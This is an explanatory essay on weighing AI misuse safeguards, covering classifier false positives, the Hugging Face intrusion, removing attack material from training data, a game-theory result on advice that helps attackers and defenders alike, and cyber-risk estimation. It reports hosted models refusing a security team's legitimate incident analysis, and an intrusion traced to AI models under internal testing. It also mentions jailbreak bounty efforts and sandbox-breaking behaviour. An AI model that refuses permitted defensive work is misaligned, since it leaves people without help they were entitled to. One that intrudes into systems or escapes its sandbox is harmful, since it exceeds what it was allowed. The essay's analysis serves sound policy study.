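Outside testers, whose questions were harder and more technical than most, triggered the safeguards more often. The Decoder reported that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis saw a fallback or refusal on roughly 8% to 9% of its tasks, mostly scientific ones. It also quoted a medical physicist who could not use the model because the work involves the word "nuclear". According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the fallback rate varied widely between tests and reached 100% on ProgramBench.

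None of these figures shows how many malicious requests got an answer. The closest evidence comes from people hired or invited to attack the safeguards. Participants in an outside bounty programme found no universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour) in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. These results help show how hard the safeguards are to defeat, but not how often they miss malicious requests in ordinary use. A developer would struggle to measure that, because a malicious request that gets past the classifier looks like any other request.

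Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks considerably. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules that define what the biology classifier should catch, described benign uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. By November, early tests of Fable 5.2 showed about 55% fewer blocks than its predecessor, with 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic describes the new safeguards as equally robust.

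If the new classifier catches malicious requests as well as the old one did, the change was a risk-superior move, and many of the earlier false positives came from an imprecise classifier rather than an unavoidable conflict between safety and usefulness. But a developer could also cut blocks by 55% just by loosening the filter. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need to know how many malicious requests each version missed on the same tests.

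### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion. OpenAI (2026) later traced it to its own models, which it had been testing internally. The intruder left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's security team used AI agents to read the log and work out what the intruder had touched, and first tried leading models hosted by other companies.

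Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that analysing the incident meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code to hosted models, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ran it on its own machines, and completed in hours an analysis that would usually take days. According to Fortune (2026), a later report by Hugging Face identified the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

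The incident is good evidence that false positives can affect defenders during a real attack. It is weaker evidence of how much harm they do, since the disclosure doesn't give the time lost. Running the analysis locally also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives vetted security teams fuller use of its models.

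*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco's threat-research group Talos, is named for the time defenders lose when a safeguard mistakes their work for an attack. Bianco argues that attackers don't lose this time, because they can pick a model that doesn't refuse or strip the safety training out of one that does. Hugging Face could change models quickly because it works with open-weight models every day, but most organisations could not. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback ready.

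If attackers have good alternatives, the case for a strict filter is much weaker. Suppose four out of five attackers the filter blocks in the invented example get equally good help elsewhere. The filter then prevents the harm from only 198 malicious requests instead of 990, and it is worthwhile only if each of those requests would have done over 250 times the harm of a wrongful refusal.

But Bianco's claim that attackers lose nothing holds only if the unrestricted models are as good as the restricted ones. He writes that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, which implies that some remains. Defenders can also use open-weight models, as Hugging Face did, so a wrongful refusal does less harm to anyone with the equipment and skill to run one. His complaint is therefore most convincing for smaller organisations, which depend on hosted models and have no substitute when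 one refuses.

### Errors that cannot be undone

The main argument for strict filters is that if a model gives someone crucial help with a biological weapon, the developer cannot take it back. A biologist whom a filter wrongly blocks, by contrast, can reword the question, use another model or apply for special access.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that dangerous work is hard to tell from ordinary research. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom, and growing a pathogen is a normal step in making a live vaccine. Someone with bad intentions can describe a harmful project in the same terms.

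Irreversibility matters, but it doesn't settle how strict a filter should be, because that also depends on the probability that an answer leads to a serious attack. This probability is very small, and nobody has measured it directly. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs €20 of a user's time. The filter in the invented example is then worth using if the average answer to a malicious request does more than about €1,000 of harm. Now suppose those answers could contribute to an attack costing €1 billion. If one answer in 10,000 led to such an attack, the expected harm per answer would be €100,000 and the filter would be easy to justify. If only one in a million did, the expected harm would be €1,000 and the filter would roughly break even.

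A developer can loosen a strict filter after learning more, as Anthropic did with biology, but it can't reverse the harm that a loose filter allows in the meantime. Anthropic adds that the alternative to a broad filter was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. Compared with that delay, the blocked biologists lost little, and people in other fields got the model sooner. These seem good reasons to launch with a crude filter, but they become weaker once the developer could replace it with a more precise one.

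The argument is also weaker in cybersecurity, because a wrongful refusal there can do lasting damage. A hospital that cannot analyse an intrusion in time may permanently lose patient records. Rewording the request or waiting for approval is reasonable for someone planning next month's experiment, but it does little to help a team whose network is under attack.

### Removing dangerous material from training

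Filters offer little protection for an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads it can run it without them. The developer can instead try to keep the dangerous ability out of the model. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not add to what freely available models can do.

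Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts on a test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The company's earlier model, K3, solved 33.3%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more of the training that follows initial training on text. Without the cuts, that extra training would have raised the score by 57 percentage points. The cuts reduced this gain by less than ten points, probably because a model that gets better at programming in general also gets better at breaking programs, even if it is trained on fewer examples of attacks.

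The cuts also did little to limit what an attacker could obtain. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker could use that instead. The effect might be larger if every developer of open models made similar cuts.

Removing material from the training data doesn't require judging users' intentions, so it has no false positives in the usual sense, and an attacker can't recover the missing ability by rewording a request. But every user gets the weaker model, including a security team that runs it for the reasons Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2. A company that hosts its model can switch off a classifier for defenders whose identity it has checked, whereas Moonshot can't make an equivalent exception. Someone with enough data and computing power could retrain the downloaded model on the kind of material Moonshot left out, and the test scores don't measure how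 much this would cost. The scores also measure only attacking ability, so defenders could lose more or less than 9.5 points.

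## When advice that helps defenders must also help attackers

A more precise classifier reduces false positives, but some questions look the same whether a defender or an attacker asks them. Mattsson and colleagues give an everyday example in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it declined. They then wrote that a coworker might try to make them unhappy and asked what to expect. It listed tactics such as correcting someone publicly over small things, which a bully could also get by asking the second question.

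A cleverer answer might help the target without helping the bully. When the researchers asked for one, Claude replied that "you can't make an answer that works only for sincere people" and suggested keeping notes and talking to a trusted colleague. That advice is safer, but the target may lose something by not hearing the tactics. Mattsson and colleagues used game theory to find out whether such a conflict is unavoidable or whether nobody has found the right answer yet.

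### Two best strategies

Their main model is a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Both sides act at the same time and know the payoffs, but neither has enough computing power to work out the best way to play every game. An AI without that limit gives advice that both sides can read. The advice is recipient-blind, meaning the AI doesn't know who is reading and can't adapt its answer.

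In an invented example, a security team can watch one of three servers on a given night, and an attacker can hit one. An attack on the watched server fails. The table shows the team's loss in millions of euros.

| | Attacker hits database | Attacker hits website | Attacker hits wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team watches database | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Team watches website | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Team watches wiki | 3 | 1 | 0 |

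If the team always watches the database, an attacker who realises this will hit the website and cost the team €1 million. The team does better by choosing at random, watching the database with probability 3/4 and the website with probability 1/4. An attack on the database then costs €750,000 on average (a quarter of €3 million), an attack on the website costs the same, and an attack on the wiki costs €500,000. This mix is the team's maximin strategy because every other mix has a higher worst-case average loss.

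The attacker's counterpart is the minimax strategy, which makes the team's best expected result as bad as possible. The attacker hits the database with probability 1/4 and the website with probability 3/4. On average, the team then loses €750,000 if it watches either of those servers and €1.5 million if it watches the wiki. The attacker usually targets the website, though it is less valuable, because the team usually guards the database. The team's guaranteed maximum average loss and the attacker's guaranteed minimum are both €750,000, and John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two are equal in every game of this kind.

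### From one strategy to the other

Anyone can find both strategies by hand when there are three servers, but with thousands of options that affect one another, the hard part is discovering which ones belong in the mix. The central lemma in Mattsson and colleagues' paper is that the defender's best strategy reveals which options those are.

An attacker who reads the team's strategy sees that it ignores the wiki, and can calculate that the database and the website are the two most profitable targets. The attacker then only needs to find the probabilities of attacking each, which must make the team's expected loss the same whether it watches the database or the website. If q is the probability of attacking the database, the team expects to lose 1 − q when it watches the database and 3q when it watches the website, so q = 1/4. A larger game has more equations, but a computer can solve them quickly.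 The lemma covers "generic" games, in which no mix of k options leaves the opponent with more than k equally good replies. Almost all games meet this condition.

The theorem follows from the lemma. Suppose the attacker can solve every problem the defender can, and can also solve systems of equations like the one above. Then these conditions cannot all hold:

- Full help for the defender: in every game, the advice lets the defender compute her maximin strategy.
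- Less than full help for the attacker: in at least one game, the attacker still can't compute his minimax strategy.
- Recipient-blind advice: both sides get the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

The proof is short. If public advice lets the defender compute her best strategy, the attacker can compute it too, since he can compute anything she can. By the lemma, he can then compute his own best strategy. This is true of every game, so the second condition fails.

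Any two of the conditions can hold together, as long as the attacker needs help. The AI could tell only the defender, tell everyone, or say nothing.

Whether the attacker needs help depends on an unproved conjecture. Mattsson and colleagues assume that he can solve problems in a class called DET, which contains everything that reduces to computing a determinant, including these systems of equations. Finding a best strategy from scratch is among the hardest problems in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of their size. P contains DET, and the conjecture is that the two classes differ. If they were the same, the attacker could find his strategy without the AI. The second condition would then fail even if the AI gave no advice, and the theorem would be true but uninformative.

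Most computer scientists expect the classes to differ. Many processors can share the work on a problem in DET and finish very quickly, whereas the hardest problems in P seem to require one step after another. That impression can be wrong for a particular problem. In June 2026, five researchers showed that processors can share the work of pairing n men with n women who are willing to date them, a question that *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) traces to the 1980s. But matching isn't known to be one of the hardest problems in P. A similar result for any of those would apply to every problem in P.

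The paper also gives a version that rests on the better-known conjecture P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. A defender divides guards of different strengths between two targets, left and right. The attacker sends a force equal to half the guards' total strength against one target, and the stronger side wins. If the two sides are equal, the defender wins on the right, and a coin toss decides the winner on the left.

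If the guards can form two equally strong groups, the attacker should choose the left target with probability 2/3, and otherwise with probability 1/2. For example, guards with strengths 3, 1, 1 and 1 can split equally, but guards with strengths 4, 1 and 1 can't. For hundreds of guards with large and varied strengths, no known fast method always determines whether an equal split exists. But the defender's best plan splits the guards equally whenever possible, so an attacker who reads the plan can find out by adding up the strengths in each group.

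Neither conjecture has a proof. In November 2026 Anthropic proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, about computing with only addition and multiplication. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained that the proof doesn't provide a technique for separating the traditional classes. In a later post, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he wrote that he believes P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

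### Facts that only the AI knows

An AI can also supply facts. In a second model, the players can calculate anything but don't know a fact that affects their payoffs. They agree on how likely each possibility is and believe whatever the AI reveals.

In the simplest of these games, treasure is in one of two places with equal probability, and each player searches one. If only one player picks the right place, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both pick the same place, right or wrong, each gets 1/2. Without advice, the defender averages 1/2. If the AI tells only her where the treasure is, she always picks the right place and the attacker also picks it half the time, so her average rises to 3/4. If the AI tells both players, they go to the same place and she gets 1/2, the same as her average without advice.

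Another game is more encouraging. Four situations are equally likely, the defender chooses up or down, and the attacker chooses left or right.

| Situation | The defender gets 1, rather than 0, if |
|---|---|
| A | she chooses down |
| B | she chooses up |
| C | the attacker chooses right |
| D | the attacker chooses left |

Without advice, she gets 1/2 on average. If the AI announces the situation every time, she wins in A and B and the attacker wins in C and D, so her average is still 1/2. But suppose the AI announces A and B when they occur and sends the same message in C and D. She gets 1 in A and B and an average of 1/2 in C and D, or 3/4 overall. The attacker reads every message but gains nothing from any of them. The AI also has no reason to abandon this policy, because revealing C or D would cut her payoff there from 1/2 to 0.

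This is similar to publishing the fix for a software flaw while withholding the working attack, which succeeds because each fact is useful to only one side. When both sides want the same fact, such as the location of an unpatched flaw, the situation is closer to the treasure game.

Choosing what to reveal can be computationally hard. *On the Hardness of Signaling* (2014) proves, under a further complexity assumption, that no efficient algorithm always finds the public disclosure policy that is best for one player in a zero-sum game of this type. A developer might therefore know that a good policy exists but be unable to find it.

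### Help that backfires

When one side's gain isn't exactly the other's loss, an AI trying to help the defender can leave her worse off, even if only she receives its advice. In the next game, the defender can guess which of two equally likely situations is the true one, or decline to guess. Each cell gives her payoff, then the attacker's.

| | Attacker plays left | Attacker plays right |
|---|---|---|
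| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender declines | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Defender guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without the AI, the defender declines to guess because the loss from a wrong guess is too large to risk. The attacker expects this and plays right, and she gets 3. With the AI, she always knows the answer, and whatever the attacker does, guessing correctly earns her 1 more than declining. The attacker knows that the AI exists and that she will guess correctly, so he plays left, and she gets 2 instead of 3. Checking users' identities wouldn't prevent this loss, since the attacker never sees the AI's advice.

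In the last game, the advice is public. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the AI observes which. The AI can reveal the defender's strength and prove it.

| What the attacker does | If she is strong | If she is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Stays away | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |
| Attacks on a small scale | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Attacks in force | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |

An attacker who doesn't know whether the defender is strong or weak expects 1/2 from attacking in force, 3/2 from a small attack and 1 from staying away. He chooses the small attack, and the defender gets 2. If an AI is present and sees that she is strong, it says so, because the attacker then leaves her alone and she gets 3. But the attacker can now infer from the AI's silence that she is weak, so he attacks in force and she gets −10. Her average payoff with the AI is (3 − 10) / 2 = −3.5.

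The defender would do better if the AI could bind itself in advance to say nothing. She would lose 1 when strong and save 12 when weak, an average gain of 5.5. But attackers have to believe that the AI will stay silent. A promise isn't enough, since the AI has a reason to break it whenever it sees a strong defender. A developer could make the commitment more credible by never giving the AI information about the defender's strength. A similar problem could arise if an AI service certified well-protected companies, because attackers might concentrate on those without a certificate.

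### Which conditions hold in practice

Equal access is the condition that developers can change most directly. Identity checks and access programmes for vetted users let the AI advise defenders without advising everyone else. Encryption can do the same if only the defender has the key. The theorem doesn't apply while these measures work, but they fail when an attacker takes over an approved account or steals the key.

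*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models how unequal access to AI affects a race between a defender and an attacker. The defender has to find a flaw, write, test and release a patch, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker needs only a working exploit, which he can also build by studying the patch. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. A welfare of −1 is roughly the damage from one flaw left fully exposed to attack for a week. When the defender had Mythos and the attacker had only the previous model, the frequency of attacks fell to 0.26 and the defender's welfare rose to −9.47.

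The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Landolt and colleagues had five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, estimate the models' abilities at each step from benchmark results, rather than measuring those abilities directly. The result comes from their assumption that the defender has a longer path, though that assumption is realistic.

The theorem also assumes a single exchange. In a longer conversation, the AI could ask questions that a real target of bullying could easily answer, or could use the person's history. But Mattsson and colleagues point out that an attacker can invent experiences or behave well for several rounds to get valuable advice later. If the advice is worth €10,000 to him and a convincing pretence costs €2,000, he will pretend. Questions therefore help most when lying is expensive or the AI can check the answer, and checking often means collecting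 more private information about honest users.

The proof holds only if the attacker can do everything the defender can. A hospital's technicians know their network's layout, so they can apply advice that would be of little use to an outsider. An amateur may lack the computing power or skill to exploit advice that a professional defender can use. The assumption of an equally capable attacker fits a well-funded criminal group better, especially one that runs its own models.

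Relaxing the zero-sum assumption can help or hurt the defender. Mattsson and colleagues adopt the assumption because it lets them define help and harm precisely, not because they think most conflicts are zero-sum. Landolt and colleagues use it as a pessimistic baseline, since an attacker who also cared about his own costs would attack less. But in the two games where a helpful AI backfires, it does so only because the sides' interests are not exactly opposed. Many chatbot requests also involve no attacker.

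A developer who can't tell users apart can still choose to give less than full help, for instance by making the advice deliberately imperfect. Moonshot did this bluntly when it cut material from its training data, which weakened the model for everyone. Small errors in the advice may do little to hinder attackers. Suppose the AI tells the security team to watch the database with probability 0.7 instead of 0.75. An attack on the database now costs the team €900,000 on average instead of €750,000, but the attacker can still learn from the advice which two servers matter and compute his exact strategy as before. To hide which servers matter, the AI would have to mislead the team about which ones to watch, which would usually cost the team more.

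Developers also face commercial pressure not to have models give deliberately imperfect advice, since they train models to satisfy requests and sell them on that ability. Users might reasonably regard deliberate errors as manipulation. After a plain refusal, a defender at least knows to look for help elsewhere.

### A trade-off of unknown size

The theorem addresses only whether a player can compute an exact best strategy, not how much that strategy is worth, so it holds whether public advice lowers or raises the defender's losses. Suppose that without advice, the security team would watch the website and the attacker would hit the database, costing the team €3 million. Public advice that both sides followed would cut this loss to €750,000 on average. But if the team would have watched the database without advice, the same attack would have cost it nothing, and the advice would raise its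 average loss to €750,000.

The team's maximin strategy caps its expected loss at €750,000 however much the attacker knows, so it protects the team even if he has read the same advice. His own best strategy is more useful against teams that ignore the advice or never receive it, because it guarantees him at least €750,000 against any of them. Publishing the advice could therefore make teams that follow it safer while putting other teams at greater risk.

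Finding a strategy is hard only when the answer must be exact. Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues note in *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* that many processors working together can efficiently find nearly optimal strategies. If both sides in the server game would accept a result within €1,000 of the best, they might find strategies without the AI, and its advice would then add little for either.

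The theorem also applies only to an AI that helps the defender fully in every game. It would not cover an AI that withheld advice in a few especially dangerous cases, and most defenders might never notice the missing advice. Whether withholding it is worthwhile depends on the same quantities as whether to block a request with a filter.

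## Estimating harms and benefits

The examples so far used invented figures for the probability of misuse, the harm misuse causes and the harm caused by refusing a defender. A developer with a real model has to estimate these figures, often before anyone outside the company has used the model.

Most of the methods for estimating harm come from older industries. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) divides the work into scenario building, which lays out the steps from a starting event to a harm, and risk estimation, which estimates each step's likelihood and severity. Jackson, Raman and colleagues trace the approach to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). They warn that it suits machines whose possible failures engineers can list in advance, and that engineers cannot do this for general-purpose AI. They also find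 no consensus on the best method, although the European Union's Code of Practice tells developers of the most advanced models to use the "state of the art".

### Building a harm estimate

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes one method in detail. A companion paper by largely the same team, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

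The analyst first chooses a scenario, which combines an attacker, a target and a means of attack. The team's categories allowed 560 combinations. The team dropped those that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others or unlikely to change much with AI, and kept nine, ranging from amateurs who divert invoice payments to governments that steal secrets. In the scenario it developed most fully, a gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in software exposed to the internet. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

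The expected harm per year is then

number of gangs × attempts per gang × probability of success × damage per success.

The analyst estimates each factor without AI, to set a baseline, and then with AI. Even the baseline takes much guesswork. To count the gangs, the team started with about 700 groups and individuals who use ransomware supplied by others, and assumed that 200 of them were gangs of the right size. It estimated that 40% of those gangs attack companies like this one, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw, which leaves about ten gangs.

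To estimate the probability that the attack succeeds, the team split it into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. The attack succeeds only if every stage does, so its probability of success is the product of the stages' probabilities.

| Stage | Without AI | With the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 66% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% |
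| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 70% |
| Encrypting the data | 80% | 82% |
| Four other stages combined | 59% | 59% |
| Whole attack | 6.4% | about 10% |

The other four stages, such as finding the valuable files and sending them out, stay the same because the team did not ask how AI would affect any stage that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

Without AI, ten gangs make 200 attempts each a year, 6.4% succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, for a total of $102 million a year. With AI, the most likely estimates are 12 gangs, 215 attempts each and about $0.91 million in damage per success. The success rate at any single stage of an attack rises by no more than 11 percentage points, but the gains compound, so the chance of completing the whole attack rises by about 60%. Together, these estimates give a total of roughly $240 million a year, so the marginal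 risk, the part that AI adds, is about $140 million a year.

The figures with AI are expert estimates guided by two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench of real software flaws. For each stage, the team asked how likely a gang would be to succeed if it had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts each gave 50 estimates with ranges, discussed them and revised them. This process takes weeks or months, so the team used human experts for only one scenario, ransomware. For the others, it had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds. It also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, and the right-hand column of the table shows their estimates.

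Multiplying the most likely values is easy to follow, but it hides the uncertainty. There might be only one such gang, or 40. The team therefore used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values and repeats the process many thousands of times. With the AI of late 2025, the middle 90% of results run from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. The most common result is about $103 million. Its closeness to the $102 million baseline is a coincidence, because the peak of a simulated distribution need not match the product of the most likely values.

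### Where the estimates break down

The baseline is uncertain. The team had three estimates of how many attacks a gang attempts each year: 150 from the hours available, 350 from past attacks and 400 from the income a gang would need. It settled on 200. But the estimate of 350 started from evidence of three or four successful attacks per person per year, or about 35 for a gang of ten. At 200 attempts and a 6.4% success rate, a gang succeeds only about 13 times. Using 35 successes instead would raise the baseline from $102 million to about $280 million, a larger change than adding AI makes.

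Multiplying the average success rates of an attack's stages can also give the wrong answer, because the stages often depend on each other. Suppose half of all companies have weak defences and half have strong ones. An attacker has a 90% chance of getting into a weak company and, once inside, a 90% chance of spreading. At a strong company both chances are 10%. Each stage succeeds half the time on average, so multiplying the averages gives 25%. The true figure is 41%, the average of 81% and 1%, because the companies that are easy to enter are also easy to spread through.

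*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends Bayesian networks for such problems. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. In this example, an arrow would run from the quality of a company's defences to each of the two stages, and the network would give the correct 41%. Analysts can also update the probabilities with evidence. If an attacker has got in, the probability that the company's defences are weak rises from 50% to 90%, and the chance of spreading rises to 82%. The report applies this method to phishing, which it breaks down into measurable variables.

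However, someone has to fill in a Bayesian network's probability tables. A yes-or-no variable that depends on five others needs 32 probabilities, and experts find even a few hard to judge. SaferAI's nine cyber models also use Bayesian networks, but simpler ones, in which experts estimate the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, assuming the previous one did. This deals with the problem above if the experts do adjust their answers, but it leaves out links between success and the number of attacks. For example, if AI made ransomware much more profitable, more gangs would take it up, and companies would spend more on defence.

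The experts' answers give some reason for caution. One expert gave a value with AI that was three times lower than the baseline without it, apparently by overlooking the baseline. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. In a small but more encouraging test in the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues gave a reviewer 12 baseline probabilities, three of them deliberately false, and he objected to all three. But he was checking claims about attacks that already happen, which is easier than predicting what a new AI will change.

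Benchmarks also leave a gap, because they measure what an AI can do rather than the harm that follows. Murray and colleagues had no test of persuasion, so they used Cybench to estimate how AI would affect ransom negotiations, and admitted that it was a poor fit. They also assumed that criminals could use all of the AI's abilities. A developer with good safeguards could multiply the result by the probability that an attacker gets past them, but would have to estimate that probability too.

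Rare disasters are especially easy to miss, because an expert thinking about a typical attack may leave them out entirely. An attack that has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $100 billion adds $100 million to the expected yearly harm, about as much as the whole ransomware baseline.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. The models seem more useful for finding where people disagree, or which stage of an attack is most worth blocking, than for judging whether the total harm is acceptable.

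### Choosing a baseline

The nine cyber models use a world without AI as their baseline, but a different baseline can greatly change the result. Suppose a certain kind of attack caused $120 million in harm in 2023. Today it would cause $100 million without any AI, and it causes $180 million with the AI models already available. A new AI model would raise this to $190 million. The added harm is $90 million compared with no AI, $70 million compared with 2023, and $10 million compared with existing AI models.

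Developers have chosen different baselines. A survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, found that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Microsoft, Amazon and Meta compared new models with tools already available. The companies revise these policies, so some may have changed since the survey.

A fixed baseline is consistent, but crime also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. In the example, the 2023 figure includes $20 million of losses that would have disappeared anyway. Comparing with existing tools avoids this problem but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If a developer accepts any release that adds less than $15 million in yearly harm, it will accept eight releases that add $10 million each, raising the total from $100 million to $180 million a year.

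*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as especially dangerous for open-weight models, because each model becomes part of the baseline for the next and the developer can't recall it if the estimate proves wrong. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. Even a careful comparison made at release can go out of date, since users can later retrain an open model and weaken its safeguards.

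Whatever the baseline, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. The paper also says it is unclear whether a developer should count the models it expects competitors to release.

The sensible baseline for a decision about a single release is what would happen if the developer withheld the model, given the tools attackers already have or will soon have. If an equally capable open model would appear in six months anyway, withholding this one prevents only six months of added harm and delays its benefits by only six months. A regulator who wants to know whether the total risk from AI is tolerable needs to compare it with the risk in a fixed year or in a world without AI. A developer could publish both figures, which would expose risk creep, where each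 release adds little risk but the total keeps growing.

### Measuring the benefits

Estimates of benefits are usually much cruder than estimates of harms. The nine cyber models hold defences constant, partly because Murray and colleagues expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. This is understandable in a first attempt, but it assumes that AI won't improve defences, and how much it would is one of the main questions in a release decision.

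One reason for the imbalance is that regulators and safety frameworks call for developers to assess risks. The Frontier Model Forum leaves weighing benefits against harms to future work. Another reason is that an attack that never happened leaves nothing to count, unlike a successful attack, which can leave a ransom note, an insurance claim and perhaps a court case.

Some of the tools for measuring harm could also measure benefits. BountyBench tests whether an AI can find, exploit and patch security flaws. Researchers could also recruit defenders for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. These tests would measure ability, so a developer would also need evidence from actual use.

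The number of flaws an AI finds is easy to report but is a poor measure of benefit by itself. Suppose the AI reports 10,000 flaws, of which programmers confirm 4,000 and fix 1,500. If attackers would have exploited 2% of the fixed flaws, the AI has helped prevent 30 from being exploited. If each would have caused $5 million in damage, the benefit is $150 million. The 2% affects this estimate as much as any other number does, and it is the hardest to measure. Researchers could estimate it by checking how often attackers exploit similar flaws that stay unfixed.

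The time it takes to patch a flaw is a better measure if it is counted until users install the patch. Murray and colleagues cite a 2023 British government paper that found that criminals often have a working exploit within a week of a patch's release, while a tenth of devices may still lack the patch four months later. An AI that helps a vendor write the patch in two days instead of 20 does not protect the devices that still lack it.

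The most direct measure of the benefit of access is the number of intrusions avoided. A developer with more applicants for its model than places could admit them in random order and compare those with access to those still waiting. Suppose 1,000 organisations with access suffer 40 intrusions in a year, and 1,000 without it suffer 60. The best estimate is that access prevented 20 intrusions, but chance makes that figure uncertain by about 20 in either direction, so even a trial of this size could barely distinguish a large benefit from none. The trial could also exaggerate the benefit to society if attackers switched to the organisations without access.

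### The attacks of autumn 2026

Recent attack figures show how hard it is to separate the effect of AI from other causes. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

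Japan has more precise numbers. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026). That is about 52 a day, at least seven times the spring rate. Many of the breaches may have involved AI.

The rise is too large to dismiss, and the NCSC's account of how attackers work makes AI a plausible cause of much of it. But the Japanese figure is a count of reports, and a single break-in at a supplier could lead many of its customers to report a breach. Nobody knows how many reports there would have been without AI. Even if AI caused the entire increase, the total would not show which models were responsible, so a developer can't use it to estimate how much harm one more release would add. The NCSC's account suggests that withholding a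 new model would leave attackers with several of the tools they already use. It also suggests that attackers can get around access restrictions, since some bought their access from resellers.

Neither set of figures includes intrusions that defenders prevented with AI, so the figures show that attackers gained something, but not whether defenders gained more.

### An invented release decision

The numbers in the following hypothetical decision stay fixed so that different decision methods can be applied to the same facts. A developer has trained a model that is very good at finding software flaws, a dual-use ability. The developer can withhold the model, release it generally, or offer vetted access (release only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked).

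The outcome depends on whether defenders or attackers adopt the model faster. The developer estimates a probability of 0.7 for defenders and 0.3 for attackers. The table shows the effects of releasing the model compared with withholding it, with savings and lives saved as positive numbers. It includes lives because attacks can shut down hospitals and emergency services.

| Option | Defenders adopt faster (0.7) | Attackers adopt faster (0.3) | Expected effect |
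|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetted access | +$4 billion, +40 lives | −$1 billion, −10 lives | +$2.5 billion, +25 lives |
| General release | +$10 billion, +100 lives | −$12 billion, −300 lives | +$3.4 billion, −20 lives |

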